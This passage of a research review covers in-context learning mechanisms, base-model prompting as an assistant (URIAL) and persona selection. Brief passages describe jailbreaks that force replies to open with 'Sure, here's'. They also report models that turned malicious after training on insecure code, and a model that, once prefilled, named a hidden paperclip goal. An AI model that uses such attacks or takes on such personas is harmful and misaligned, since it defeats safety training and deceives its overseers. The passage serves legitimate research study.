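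The researchers changed the demonstrations in two further tests. In the first, they scrambled the letters of the texts, turning "I like it" into "tkl iieI", but left the labels alone. Removing the learning heads made little difference, while removing the recognition heads lowered accuracy as much as before. In the second, they kept the texts and replaced the labels with numbers, such as 0 for "negative" and 1 for "positive". Removing the recognition heads had little effect, while removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy.

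Yang and colleagues attribute the second result to the change of label set, since the recognition heads had supported the old labels. But this explanation does not fit well with their finding that recognition heads are similar across tasks. In the Llama models, removing the recognition heads found with "positive" and "negative" brought accuracy close to zero even on two datasets with answers such as "true" and "false". These heads may therefore support many kinds of word labels, while other parts of the model supply digits. In three of the seven datasets, the query also listed the possible answers, so the model did not need the demonstrations to find them.

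### A narrower meaning of recognition

Pan and colleagues' earlier definition of recognition includes answering from prior knowledge. Yang and colleagues exclude this, so they count choosing between the two labels as learning, even if the model would have made the same choice without seeing how the demonstrations paired texts with labels.

*Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) uses the same narrow distinction. It splits a task vector into two components, one meant to favour the labels over all other tokens and one meant to favour the right label over the wrong one. Adding the first component barely changed the model's preference between the labels. By contrast, the "task recognition head" that Gibson and colleagues found in small transformers fits the older meaning of task recognition. The head identifies which stored chain produced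 a sequence, and the network then predicts from that chain.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the top learning heads are at layer 17 on average and the top recognition heads at layer 26. A model can hardly apply a known task before identifying it, so the late recognition heads are unlikely to be where it first works out what the task is. Recognition in this narrow sense seems closer to preparing the output. Yang and colleagues tracked the scores of words across the layers and found that the right label scores higher than the wrong ones after only a few layers, while the labels as a group score higher than other words only much later.

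The learning heads may do some of what Pan and colleagues call recognition. They attend mainly to the query, whereas the recognition heads attend more to the demonstrated labels. A head that responded to a complaint in the query by raising the score of "negative", based on the word's ordinary meaning, would have a high learning score without having learned anything from the prompt. The attention pattern doesn't show whether this happens, because the query comes after the demonstrations and its hidden states may already contain information from them.

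The test with number labels counts against the simplest version of this suspicion, that the learning heads only connected complaint with the word "negative". If so, they should have become useless when the answer was 0. But they could still have supplied the query's class while other heads converted it into a number. The numbers also weren't entirely arbitrary, because the researchers always used 0 for "negative", and Pan and colleagues found that pretrained models tend to make that association anyway.

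Scrambling the demonstrated texts tests this suspicion better because it leaves the query readable. A head that relied only on prior knowledge should still have helped, but removing the learning heads made little difference. This suggests that these heads need readable demonstrations, unless accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

A third test reversed the labels in the demonstrations, and removing the learning heads raised accuracy. The paper doesn't specify whether "accuracy" means agreement with the true labels or with the reversed ones. If it means the true labels, the heads had been applying the reversed rule, which must have come from the prompt. If it means the reversed labels, the heads had been using prior knowledge that worked against that rule. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the heads perform learning or recognition in the older sense.

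One way to separate the two would be to subtract each head's average contribution under permuted demonstration labels from its contribution under the original labels, as Wang did. Prior knowledge about the query still contributes when the labels are permuted, so the subtraction should remove most of its effect and leave the part of the head's contribution that depends on how inputs are paired with labels.

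### A circuit for arbitrary labels

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how base models with 3 to 4 billion weights attach arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" to two classes of sentence. In its account, about 20 heads in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B write the class of each demonstrated sentence into the hidden state of the label that follows it. At the query, the model works out the class of the new sentence. About 90 heads in the upper layers then find the labels with a matching class and copy them. These "reader" heads resemble induction heads but match the class of a sentence rather than a token.

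To test the first step, the researchers replaced one demonstrated sentence with a sentence from the other class but kept the original label. On prompts with six demonstrations, this divided the odds of the right answer by about 18. Most of the effect passed through the part of the label's hidden state that the readers use for matching. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed the odds by about 8%, so the model seems to use a demonstrated sentence's class rather than its wording.

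The model must use the pairing to answer, but it could probably already distinguish the classes, which included sentiment, topic, and English versus Spanish. The circuit therefore shows the model learning which label goes with which class, not a new boundary between classes.

When the labels were ordinary words for the classes, the same kinds of head carried the part of the answer that followed the demonstrations. The part that followed the words' meanings came from outside the circuit. This division matches Pan and colleagues' two abilities more closely than the division between recognition heads and learning heads does. The reader heads don't fit neatly into either group, because they attend to the demonstrated labels, as recognition heads do, but favour the right one, as learning heads do.

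Gao and Gao studied only two-class prompts in detail, with at most twelve demonstrations. Even in those prompts, about 60% of the effect of changing the query's class passed through the readers, so a substantial share took other routes.

### Adding the heads' outputs to a new prompt

Removing a head can show that a model needs it, but not that its output is enough to do the task. Yang and colleagues therefore averaged each top recognition head's output over 50 prompts, summed the averages and inserted the result halfway through the model as it read a prompt without demonstrations. They did the same with the learning heads. Todd and colleagues used function vectors in a similar way but selected the heads by different criteria.

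In classification, the recognition vector raised accuracy to about the level that demonstrations gave, while the learning vector helped less. This makes sense if the model can already classify the query but tends not to reply with one of the expected words. Turning the hidden state towards the right label does little good if "film" still scores higher than either label, as in the third row of the table. In the two Qwen models, the vectors worked about equally well. Their accuracy without demonstrations was already above 20%, considerably higher than that of the other models, so they may have needed less help finding the labels.

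The order reversed when the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment in at most 30 words. A GPT model rated each review from 0 to 10 for sentiment and coherence, and in most models the learning vector gave the best reviews. Without a vector or demonstrations, one model answered the instruction with a list of questions, beginning with one about the purpose of "this review". With the learning vector, it wrote that the film was very entertaining. Results were similar for book reviews written by people, which used a much wider range of sentiment words. Yi-34B was an exception on the film reviews, where adding a vector lowered its ratings.

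This comparison puts the recognition heads at a disadvantage. A review has no fixed set of possible answers, so the researchers scored the heads using the words "positive" and "negative". A recognition vector built this way pushes the model towards those two words, which are labels for a review rather than a way to begin one. The learning vector at least separates the two sentiments. The experiment shows that finding the label words isn't enough for open-ended writing, but not whether other heads recognise what a review should look like. A recognition score for writing would need to cover the many ways a suitable text could begin.

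### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Induction heads were an early explanation for in-context learning, and Yang and colleagues associate them mainly with recognition. The top 10% of induction heads rank at about the top 20% mark for recognition, but only at about the top 50% mark for learning. Removing the induction heads also had much the same effect as removing the recognition heads.

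The overlap between recognition heads and induction heads is partly due to how the researchers identified induction heads. They measured how much attention a head pays from the end of the prompt to the demonstrated labels. Recognition heads also attend to those labels, so a recognition head can count as an induction head even if it doesn't generally continue repeated patterns.

A stricter measure gives a different result. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified induction heads by testing attention heads on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. They compared these with function-vector heads, selected by Todd and colleagues' method, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

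Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly distinct. In seven models, none of the top 2% of heads by induction score was in the top 2% by function-vector score, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. Yang and colleagues incorrectly cite this work as having found a strong overlap. But the two scores are correlated, since the top heads of one kind typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. Removing many induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that work as function-vector heads.

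Yin and Steinhardt first removed 1 to 20% of the heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy somewhat on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations, but removing function-vector heads lowered it more. They then repeated the test but left the top 2% of the other kind in place. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy little more than removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds were about equally important.

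Earlier researchers reached a different conclusion partly because they measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrinks as models grow. Continuing a long document and doing a task from ten examples both use context, but they rely on different heads.

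Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and accuracy with demonstrations began to rise around the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000. Many of them had started as induction heads, but none changed in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that copying is a first step towards a more abstract mechanism. Alternatively, the same heads may do both jobs and copy less later in training. However, removing function-vector heads that show little induction still hurts accuracy considerably, which is evidence against this second explanation. Testing the first explanation directly would require suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

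The balance between the two kinds also depends on how a model gets its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary model of 3 billion weights with two alternatives. One started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating a block of layers, after which the copies trained separately. The other applied the same block of layers twice. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

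The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, both for predicting later tokens and for doing tasks from demonstrations. In all three models, removing function-vector heads still hurt performance on those tasks more than removing induction heads did. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's main result in models built quite differently, though model size alone evidently does not determine how important induction heads are.

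### Do the two abilities compete during pretraining?

If recognition and learning use different parts of a network, training might improve one at the expense of the other. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for this competition in the models' behaviour rather than in attention heads, using the older definitions of recognition and learning. At 16 points during pretraining and at the end, they measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with abstract labels. The models had 410 million to 12 billion weights. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and the datasets were the same 16 that Pan and colleagues had used.

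An interval between two measurements counted as competitive if either recognition or learning accuracy rose and the other fell, each by more than one percentage point. The intensity of the competition is the size of the fall divided by the size of the rise. For example, if recognition rises by 4 points and learning falls by 2, the intensity is 0.5.

All the models showed some competition, and in a few it occurred in more than half of the intervals. The rate was 37.5% in OLMo-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and 56% in MiniCPM-2B. Wang and colleagues conclude that competition is widespread, but the counts alone aren't enough to show this, because two accuracies that changed independently, each as likely to rise as to fall, would move in opposite directions half the time. The rate also depended on how often the researchers measured accuracy. With 8, 16 and 32 measurements, it rose from 12.5% to 53% in Pythia-6.9B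 but fell from 62.5% to 37.5% in MiniCPM-2B.

Wang and colleagues also claim that models with less intense competition end up better at in-context learning. The correlation between average intensity and final accuracy was −0.59, but the study covered only eleven models. With so few, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance slightly more than one time in 20. The models also differed in size and training data, either of which could affect both intensity and accuracy. Within the Pythia family, where training was otherwise the same, intensity generally fell as size increased. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger networks have enough capacity to keep the two abilities separate. Researchers could test this by tracking the relevant heads through training.

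They also tried to combine the abilities after training. They took the version of Pythia-1B that was best with random labels and the version that was best with abstract labels, gave each its own kind of prompt, and averaged their predictions with weights based on each version's performance. The pair reached 56.3% accuracy, compared with 44.6% for the final Pythia-1B and 51.7% for Pythia-12B, both with correctly labelled demonstrations. But a pair of versions chosen at random reached 52.7%, so about 8 of the 12 points gained over the single small model did not depend on selecting the versions that were best at recognition and at learning.

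## Why format and tone matter so much when a base model is prompted as an assistant

Most of the experiments on labels and attention heads used tasks with a short list of possible answers. People ask an assistant for recipes, explanations and advice, where many different replies would do. A base model often has enough knowledge to write one of them, but it may not answer when given only a question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model may instead repeat the question, add further questions or supply more background, and that any answer it does give may be incoherent or not very helpful.

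A base model given a single question has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. The question is weak evidence, so several continuations are plausible. In a worksheet, another question usually follows. On a forum, people often go on to explain why they are asking. An FAQ page may list all its questions at the top and repeat each one above its answer.

Researchers call it in-context alignment when a prompt alone makes a base model behave as an assistant. In early experiments, the style of the example answers mattered at least as much as their topic.

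### What tuning changes, token by token

Developers normally turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations, then using reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answers people prefer. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tuned a model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples and got surprisingly good results. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost wholly from pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

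Lin and colleagues tested this hypothesis by comparing tuned models with the base models they came from. The tuned model first answered a question $q$, choosing its most probable token $o_t$ at each position $t$. The researchers then gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that position, and recorded how highly the base model ranked the same token:

$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

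They called a position "shifted" if the token ranked below third place. Over 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. For three pairs of models with 7 billion weights, Lin and colleagues put the share of shifted tokens at 5 to 7%. (The averages imply slightly more, 7.8%.)

Most of the shifted tokens related to style or safety, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". The facts mostly came from tokens that the base model also ranked first. In one answer, these tokens included "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length. The base model could write the answer fluently by itself when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

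This opening also shows a limit of the comparison. At every position, the base model was given the tuned model's words up to that point, which indicated what kind of text to continue. The two models differed most at the beginning. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice ranked better than fifth on average in the base model's predictions, and towards the end of an answer the base model's probability for that choice could be close to 1. We would expect this if the first few words identify the document, but later words are often easier to predict in any text.

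A small share of tokens can also make a large difference. A 200-token answer would contain 10 to 14 shifted tokens, and a single "cannot" may decide whether the rest is a refusal or a set of instructions. The figures are therefore better evidence that the knowledge comes from pretraining than that tuning is superficial.

### Three examples and a system prompt

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might replace tuning. Lin and colleagues called their version URIAL. It starts with a system prompt that describes, in general terms, a helpful, polite and honest assistant that may decline some requests. Three questions with answers follow, and the whole prompt has 1,011 tokens.

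The researchers wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT. A typical answer restates the question in an engaging way, gives a numbered list of detailed points, and ends with a short summary. One question is about renewable energy, another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the third is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money. In the third answer, the assistant sympathises with the user, explains what is wrong with the idea, and suggests something constructive.

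The comparison of URIAL with other methods used GPT-4 to score answers to 800 ordinary questions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. The averages that exclude safety were calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Average of all six scores | Average without safety | Safety | Words per answer |
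|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layout that marks where the answer begins, no examples | 2.90 | 3.16 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Plain examples | 3.18 | 3.42 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Examples similar to the question, retrieved from a collection of 800,000 | 3.72 | 4.03 | 2.17 | 157 |
| URIAL with three examples | 4.33 | 4.34 | 4.29 | 200 |
| The tuned version, Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.47 | 4.36 | 5.00 | 247 |

With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the tuned versions. It reached 4.63 on Mistral-7B, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own tuned model, and 4.74 on Llama-2-70B, compared with 4.67 for the tuned version. The models tested and the models that scored them were all from 2023. Human judges agreed with the scoring models' preferences between pairs of answers 87.8% of the time.

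The topics of the examples seemed to matter little, because a different set of three scored 4.64 on Mistral-7B, almost exactly the same as the original set. But comparing URIAL with the plain examples does not isolate the effect of style, because their system prompts also differ. URIAL also demonstrates how to respond to a harmful request, and more than half of its lead over retrieved examples comes from the safety score.

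### The same answers in different styles

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, separated these influences better by rewriting the same example answers in several styles. They measured an example's effect by how much it raised a score. For an example $c$, a set of questions $Q$ and a quality $v$ such as helpfulness,

$$\bar\delta_c^{\,v} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big[v(\text{answer to } q \text{ with } c) - v(\text{answer to } q \text{ without } c)\big]$$

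They took 20 ordinary questions with answers from UltraChat, a public collection of assistant conversations, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in four styles. The first divided the answer into an introduction, a list and a summary, the second made it longer, the third made it conversational, and the fourth combined all three changes. They then put one example at a time in a base model's prompt and had GPT-4o score the model's answers.

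| Style of the example | Change in helpfulness | Change in factuality | Change in engagement | Average change over six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.26 | +0.77 | −0.56 | +0.18 |
| Three-part | +1.19 | +1.18 | −1.63 | +0.18 |
| Longer | +1.60 | +1.37 | −1.47 | +0.37 |
| Conversational | +1.24 | +1.25 | +0.75 | +0.54 |
| All three combined | +1.69 | +1.26 | +1.32 | +1.02 |

The same questions with substantially the same answers raised the average score by 0.18 in their original form and by 1.02 in the combined style. Choosing better examples made much less difference. When Hua and colleagues compared sets of three restyled examples, those built from the most effective candidates raised scores by only about 0.1 more than those built from random ones. The gain from restyling a single example was about eight times as large, although they take the 0.1 difference as proof that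 selection is necessary.

They also tried URIAL's system prompt without its examples. Llama-2-7B scored 2.98, compared with 4.15 for the full prompt. (GPT-4o was the judge, which may be why the full prompt scored lower than in the original experiment.) The system prompt therefore does little on its own, though it could still make the examples more effective.

Rewriting an answer in a new style always changes some of its content too. A longer answer contains more detail, for example. This makes it harder to tell whether style caused the results, especially for the researchers' examples that paired harmful requests with refusals. In their original form, these examples raised the safety score by 1.93. Rewritten to refuse, give a reason and then offer advice, they raised it by 2.19. In the combined style, which worked best for ordinary questions, they raised it by only 0.31. The scores fit two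 explanations. A friendly, well-organised tone may make a refusal less effective as an example, or GPT-4o may have weakened or removed the refusals as it rewrote them.

GPT-4o's double role is another weakness, because a model may give higher scores to its own way of writing. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can reward certain styles more than people would. But the benefit doesn't seem to come only from the judge's bias, since they also report that their restyled examples gave higher accuracy than the comparison methods on questions with objectively right answers from the MT-Bench benchmark.

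### How a few words identify a document

The Bayesian account of demonstrations as evidence can explain why format and tone matter if we treat the type of document as the latent concept. The model's prediction is then an average of the predictions for each document type, weighted by how probable that type is given the prompt.

Suppose a prompt begins "What is the capital of Australia?" As an invented example, say there is a 60% chance that this line comes from a quiz, a 39.9% chance that it comes from a forum, and a 0.1% chance that it comes from a conversation with an assistant. The most probable continuation is then another quiz question.

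If an answer follows, the word "Canberra" in it is about equally likely in a quiz key, a forum reply and an assistant's answer, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. Most factual words are similar. Even if an answer contained twenty of them, each 5% more likely in an assistant transcript than in the alternatives, the odds would rise by a factor of only $1.05^{20}$, or about 2.7, and the probability that the text is an assistant transcript would go from 0.1% to 0.3%.

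Words of greeting, numbered headings and closing reminders are much more distinctive. If each is ten times likelier in a transcript than in the other documents, five of them multiply the odds by 100,000:

$$\frac{P(\text{transcript} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{quiz or forum} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 10^5 \approx 100$$

| Stylistic tokens read | Probability of an assistant transcript |
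|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 5 | 99% |

The calculation wrongly treats the tokens as independent. After "Great", the word "question" is fairly likely in many kinds of text, so it adds little new evidence. Still, three long answers have room for many distinctive phrases, so the probability that the text is a transcript should soon approach its maximum. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the number of examples made little difference. With eight examples instead of three, Llama-2-7B's average rose only from 4.33 to 4.37, and Llama-2-70B scored 4.62 with a single example.

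Plain examples are also evidence, but they may suggest a different kind of document. A question answered in a few words looks like part of a quiz or a dataset, where the next answer will also be short. With plain examples, Llama-2-7B's answers averaged 87 words, about half as many as with no examples. On this reading, the examples led the model to answer the question but also lowered the probability it assigned to the writer being a talkative assistant.

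Even the last few characters of a prompt can matter. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used language models to predict people's decisions in bargaining and other games. Each prompt described the game and what had happened so far, then ended with a piece of JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, which broke off exactly where the decision belonged. Base models then put about 90% of their probability on the allowed decisions, such as "accept" and "reject". In two variants with an unstructured ending, this share fell below 10%.

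The fragment shows that the next token has to be a decision, which resembles recognition in Yang and colleagues' narrow sense of finding the set of possible answers. It doesn't help a model predict whether a player will accept an offer. The finding is about the form of the answers, not their accuracy. The repeated layout of a sentiment prompt with four labelled reviews helps in the same way, whereas an open question in plain prose provides no such help.

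A simpler explanation for the results with restyled examples is that the model might copy their surface pattern, such as greetings and numbered lists, without inferring anything about the document. Copying a greeting would not by itself make an answer more accurate, yet Llama-2-7B's factuality score was higher with URIAL than with plain examples (4.16 compared with 3.56). Copying the list format could still explain the difference, because a longer list leaves room for more facts and a judge may trust a well-organised answer more. Better evidence that the model infers a document would be behaviour that fits the implied writer but does not appear in the examples.

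### Personas as latent concepts

A document's type includes the type of writer who produced it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that stay the same across one speaker's documents. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but the persona and the situation together make the text predictable. A model trained to predict text therefore predicts better if it infers the persona, just as Xie and colleagues' model predicted better by inferring the subject of a biography.

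Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, apply this idea to assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. The researchers do not claim the idea is new and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

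A base model can play the part of an assistant before any tuning. Marks and colleagues recall that Askell and colleagues (2021) made a rudimentary assistant by starting the prompt with fourteen conversations with a helpful character. On their account, the model was still only predicting text, but conditioning on those conversations made helpful replies the most probable continuations.

*R$^2$A* (2026) expresses persona selection in the same form as the average over latent concepts, with personas in place of concepts. One factor is the probability that the model selects a persona in the given context, and the other is how the model behaves after selecting that persona. The two factors need not correspond to separate parts of the network.

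If demonstrations select a persona by serving as evidence, the best ones should be statements that the persona is much more likely to make than an average writer. *PICLe* (2024) fine-tunes a copy of a model on statements by the desired persona, then picks the statements with the highest probability under the copy relative to the original model. This likelihood ratio is the same quantity as the factor of ten for each stylistic token in the worked example.

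Some evidence for personas comes from traits that spread beyond the training examples. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to express a desire to harm people, although the training examples contained no such statements. They argue that someone who secretly inserts vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. The broader misbehaviour did not appear when the user's request in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code. Neither result would be expected if the model simply copied its training examples, though these experiments changed the model's weights and did not use demonstrations.

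Lu and colleagues (2025), as described by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in the hidden states along which tuned models represent being an assistant. The same direction exists in their base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble an assistant, with helpful professionals near the assistant's end. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for four personality traits in OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and these largely kept their effect when used to steer the tuned version. An assistant prompt can therefore draw on representations that already exist in a base model, but these findings do not show that URIAL's greetings and lists act through them.

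The first few words of a reply can change how the model behaves in the rest of it. Marks and colleagues explain certain attacks on safety training this way. The attacker searches for a string of characters that makes the reply begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". After that opening, the most probable speaker is someone who is complying, so the model continues the reply as that speaker would.

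Fine-tuning can also work much like evidence. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on responses alone, without the instructions, and the models still learned to follow instructions. This is like keeping only one half of each demonstration in the film prompt. The training data showed what an assistant sounds like but not which response belongs to which instruction, so the models must have drawn on a relation between the two that they had learned in pretraining.

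Reinforcement learning has a similar form in theory. Shapira and colleagues cite a known result for training that rewards preferred texts but penalises departures from the base model. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability for a text $x$, $r(x)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal tuned model gives the text the probability

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

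The base probability acts as a prior, and the exponential multiplies it as a likelihood would. An extra reward of $2.3\beta$ raises a text's odds by a factor of ten, as much as one stylistic token does in the example. If the base model gives a text zero probability, no reward can make it possible. Real training only approximates this formula, and the rewards can favour truth or sound reasoning as easily as tone, so the formula does not imply that tuning is superficial.

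It does imply that tuning favours some speakers at the expense of others. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with their tuned versions and found that the base model predicted people's choices better in games of several rounds, in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. They suggest that tuned models predict that people will behave as they should, and underestimate bluffing and retaliation. The tuned models did better on one-shot games and simple lotteries, so tuning had not made them worse at prediction in general. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes base models as mixtures of personas that adapt to the context, and argues that later training removes much of this flexibility.

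### Where the prior comes from

A prompt must supply more evidence when an assistant transcript was less probable to begin with. In the worked example, reaching 99% took five stylistic tokens because the prior was only 0.1%. With a prior of 10%, three would be enough.

Pretraining data should largely determine that prior. Meta gives September 2022 as the cut-off for Llama 2's pretraining data, two months before ChatGPT was released. The data can't have included many conversations with assistants of that type, so when URIAL worked on Llama 2, the model was probably drawing on sources such as customer support, advice columns and tutorials. Conversations with AI systems have since become common online, and collections such as UltraChat are public. Unless developers filter such text out, a newer base model will have been trained on much more of it. That model may need less prompting to act as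 an assistant, and the assistant it imitates may resemble particular older products.

Stories and articles about AI also matter. Marks and colleagues point to fictional machines such as HAL 9000 as bad role models. When they started Claude Opus 4's reply with a sentence about not revealing its "secret goal", the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They think it very unlikely that the model's later training encouraged that goal.

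Changing the pretraining text tests this idea more directly. In January 2026 work on alignment pretraining, which Marks and colleagues summarise, Tice and colleagues increased the share of text describing AI systems that behave either badly or well. The assistants' behaviour after later training shifted in the same direction as the added text.

Minder and colleagues went further and wrote a persona into the pretraining text. They had a language model add short comments to about 10% of the documents in an ordinary 500-billion-token corpus. In each comment, a first-person speaker reflects on the preceding text in light of a written set of values. A special marker comes before every comment, so the model can learn that it signals a change of speaker. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

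The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion and 3 billion weights. Some read the comments introducing the persona throughout pretraining, while others read the same comments only near the end. All then received the same tuning on 300,000 conversations written in the persona's voice. On moral dilemmas unlike those in training, the larger model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often when it had read the comments throughout pretraining. The difference was about 4 points for the smaller model, which also had less training text. Reading the comments only near the end was enough for the models to resist attempts to get harmful answers.

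This complicates the idea of a prior. In Xie and colleagues' theory, a concept's prior is its share of the pretraining text, regardless of when the model reads that text. Here, both groups learned from the same comments but behaved differently. The order of training can evidently affect which persona a model adopts, or how thoroughly it has learned one. However, the evidence comes from only two small models, which differed in both size and amount of data.

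Later training also had to select the persona. When Minder and colleagues replaced the matching conversations with the ordinary answers from the same datasets, the advantage on the moral dilemmas largely disappeared. A persona can thus be present in a model without becoming its assistant if the later text does not sound like that persona. In another test, they removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the written values. The model trained on the comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing article 21% as often as it did after full tuning, while the model trained without the comments never cited it.

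It also mattered whether the comments were written in the first or third person. In trials with the smaller model, third-person comments left it about as poor at choosing the option that followed the written values as it was with no comments. It did best with first-person comments. Describing good values apparently did less to create a persona than having a speaker express them.

Minder and colleagues conclude that later training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. Their experiments show only that one tuning recipe did not do so in small models. They also measured the effect of the pretraining text only after tuning. A more direct test of the prior would prompt the untuned models with zero to eight example answers and count how many each model needs before it adopts the persona. If the comments raised the prior, the models trained on them should need fewer examples,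 as Bigelow and colleagues' models did when steering moved them towards a persona.

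## When the content of the demonstrations matters for an assistant

If example answers work mainly by showing a base model what kind of document to continue, it should matter little which question each answer belongs to. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024; a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who looked for task names in hidden states) tested this by removing, moving and replacing the answers in URIAL's prompt. They also compared URIAL with tuned models on an established benchmark, where it did worse than in its original evaluation.

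### URIAL against tuned models

The benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 scores both answers from 1 to 10. The table shows five of the nine pairs of models that Zhao and colleagues compared.

| Base model | First answer: URIAL / tuned version | Second answer: URIAL / tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
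| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

URIAL did better than the tuned model on the first answer in only two of the nine pairs, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, and in none on the second. On average, the tuned models led by 0.8 points on the first answer and 2.0 on the second.

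From Llama 2 to Llama 3, both with 70 billion weights, the first-answer score rose by only 0.10 with URIAL, but by 1.59 for the tuned version. Llama 3 may have learned more from its tuning than Llama 2 did, or URIAL's examples, which its designers chose using older models, may bring out less of what newer models can do.

### What the base model does without examples

Part of URIAL's success comes from how it picks each token. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, to zero, so the model always takes the most probable token. It also penalizes repeating earlier tokens. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first answer with no examples, compared with 6.99 with three. Without examples, the base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, but with URIAL's examples almost every setting gave similar results. The tuned model's score was steady across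 temperatures.

One possible explanation, from the Bayesian account, is that a base model that samples tokens at random will sometimes start a reply with a word that belongs in a quiz or a forum, and then continue that kind of document. Always taking the most probable token avoids many of these accidents, and the examples also make them less likely.

The score of 6.52 may flatter the base model, however. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Mistral won 2.9% of these comparisons without examples, 12.0% with one and 12.5% with three. (The examples came from a different collection, and the figures adjust for length.)

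URIAL's written rules made no clear difference on MT-Bench. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also found that the examples matter most. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B averaged 1.91 with only the question, 3.25 with the layout and the rules, and 4.28 with only the examples. However, adding the rules to the examples raised the safety score from 4.17 to 5.00.

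### More examples, or fine-tuning on them

Zhao and colleagues next added random pairs from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 instructions with answers by a GPT-4 model. First-answer scores initially rose but levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, although Llama-3.1-8B could take 250. Careful selection helped more. When they tried 100 candidates as a fourth example and kept the best, Llama's score rose from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples chosen this way raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned version's 8.27, even though the search had used MT-Bench's own questions.

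If the examples mainly identify the kind of document, we would expect performance to plateau early. Classification can behave differently. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), the Llama-3.1-8B base model was near chance on Banking77, a classification dataset, with one to five examples per class, and its accuracy was still improving between 50 and 70.

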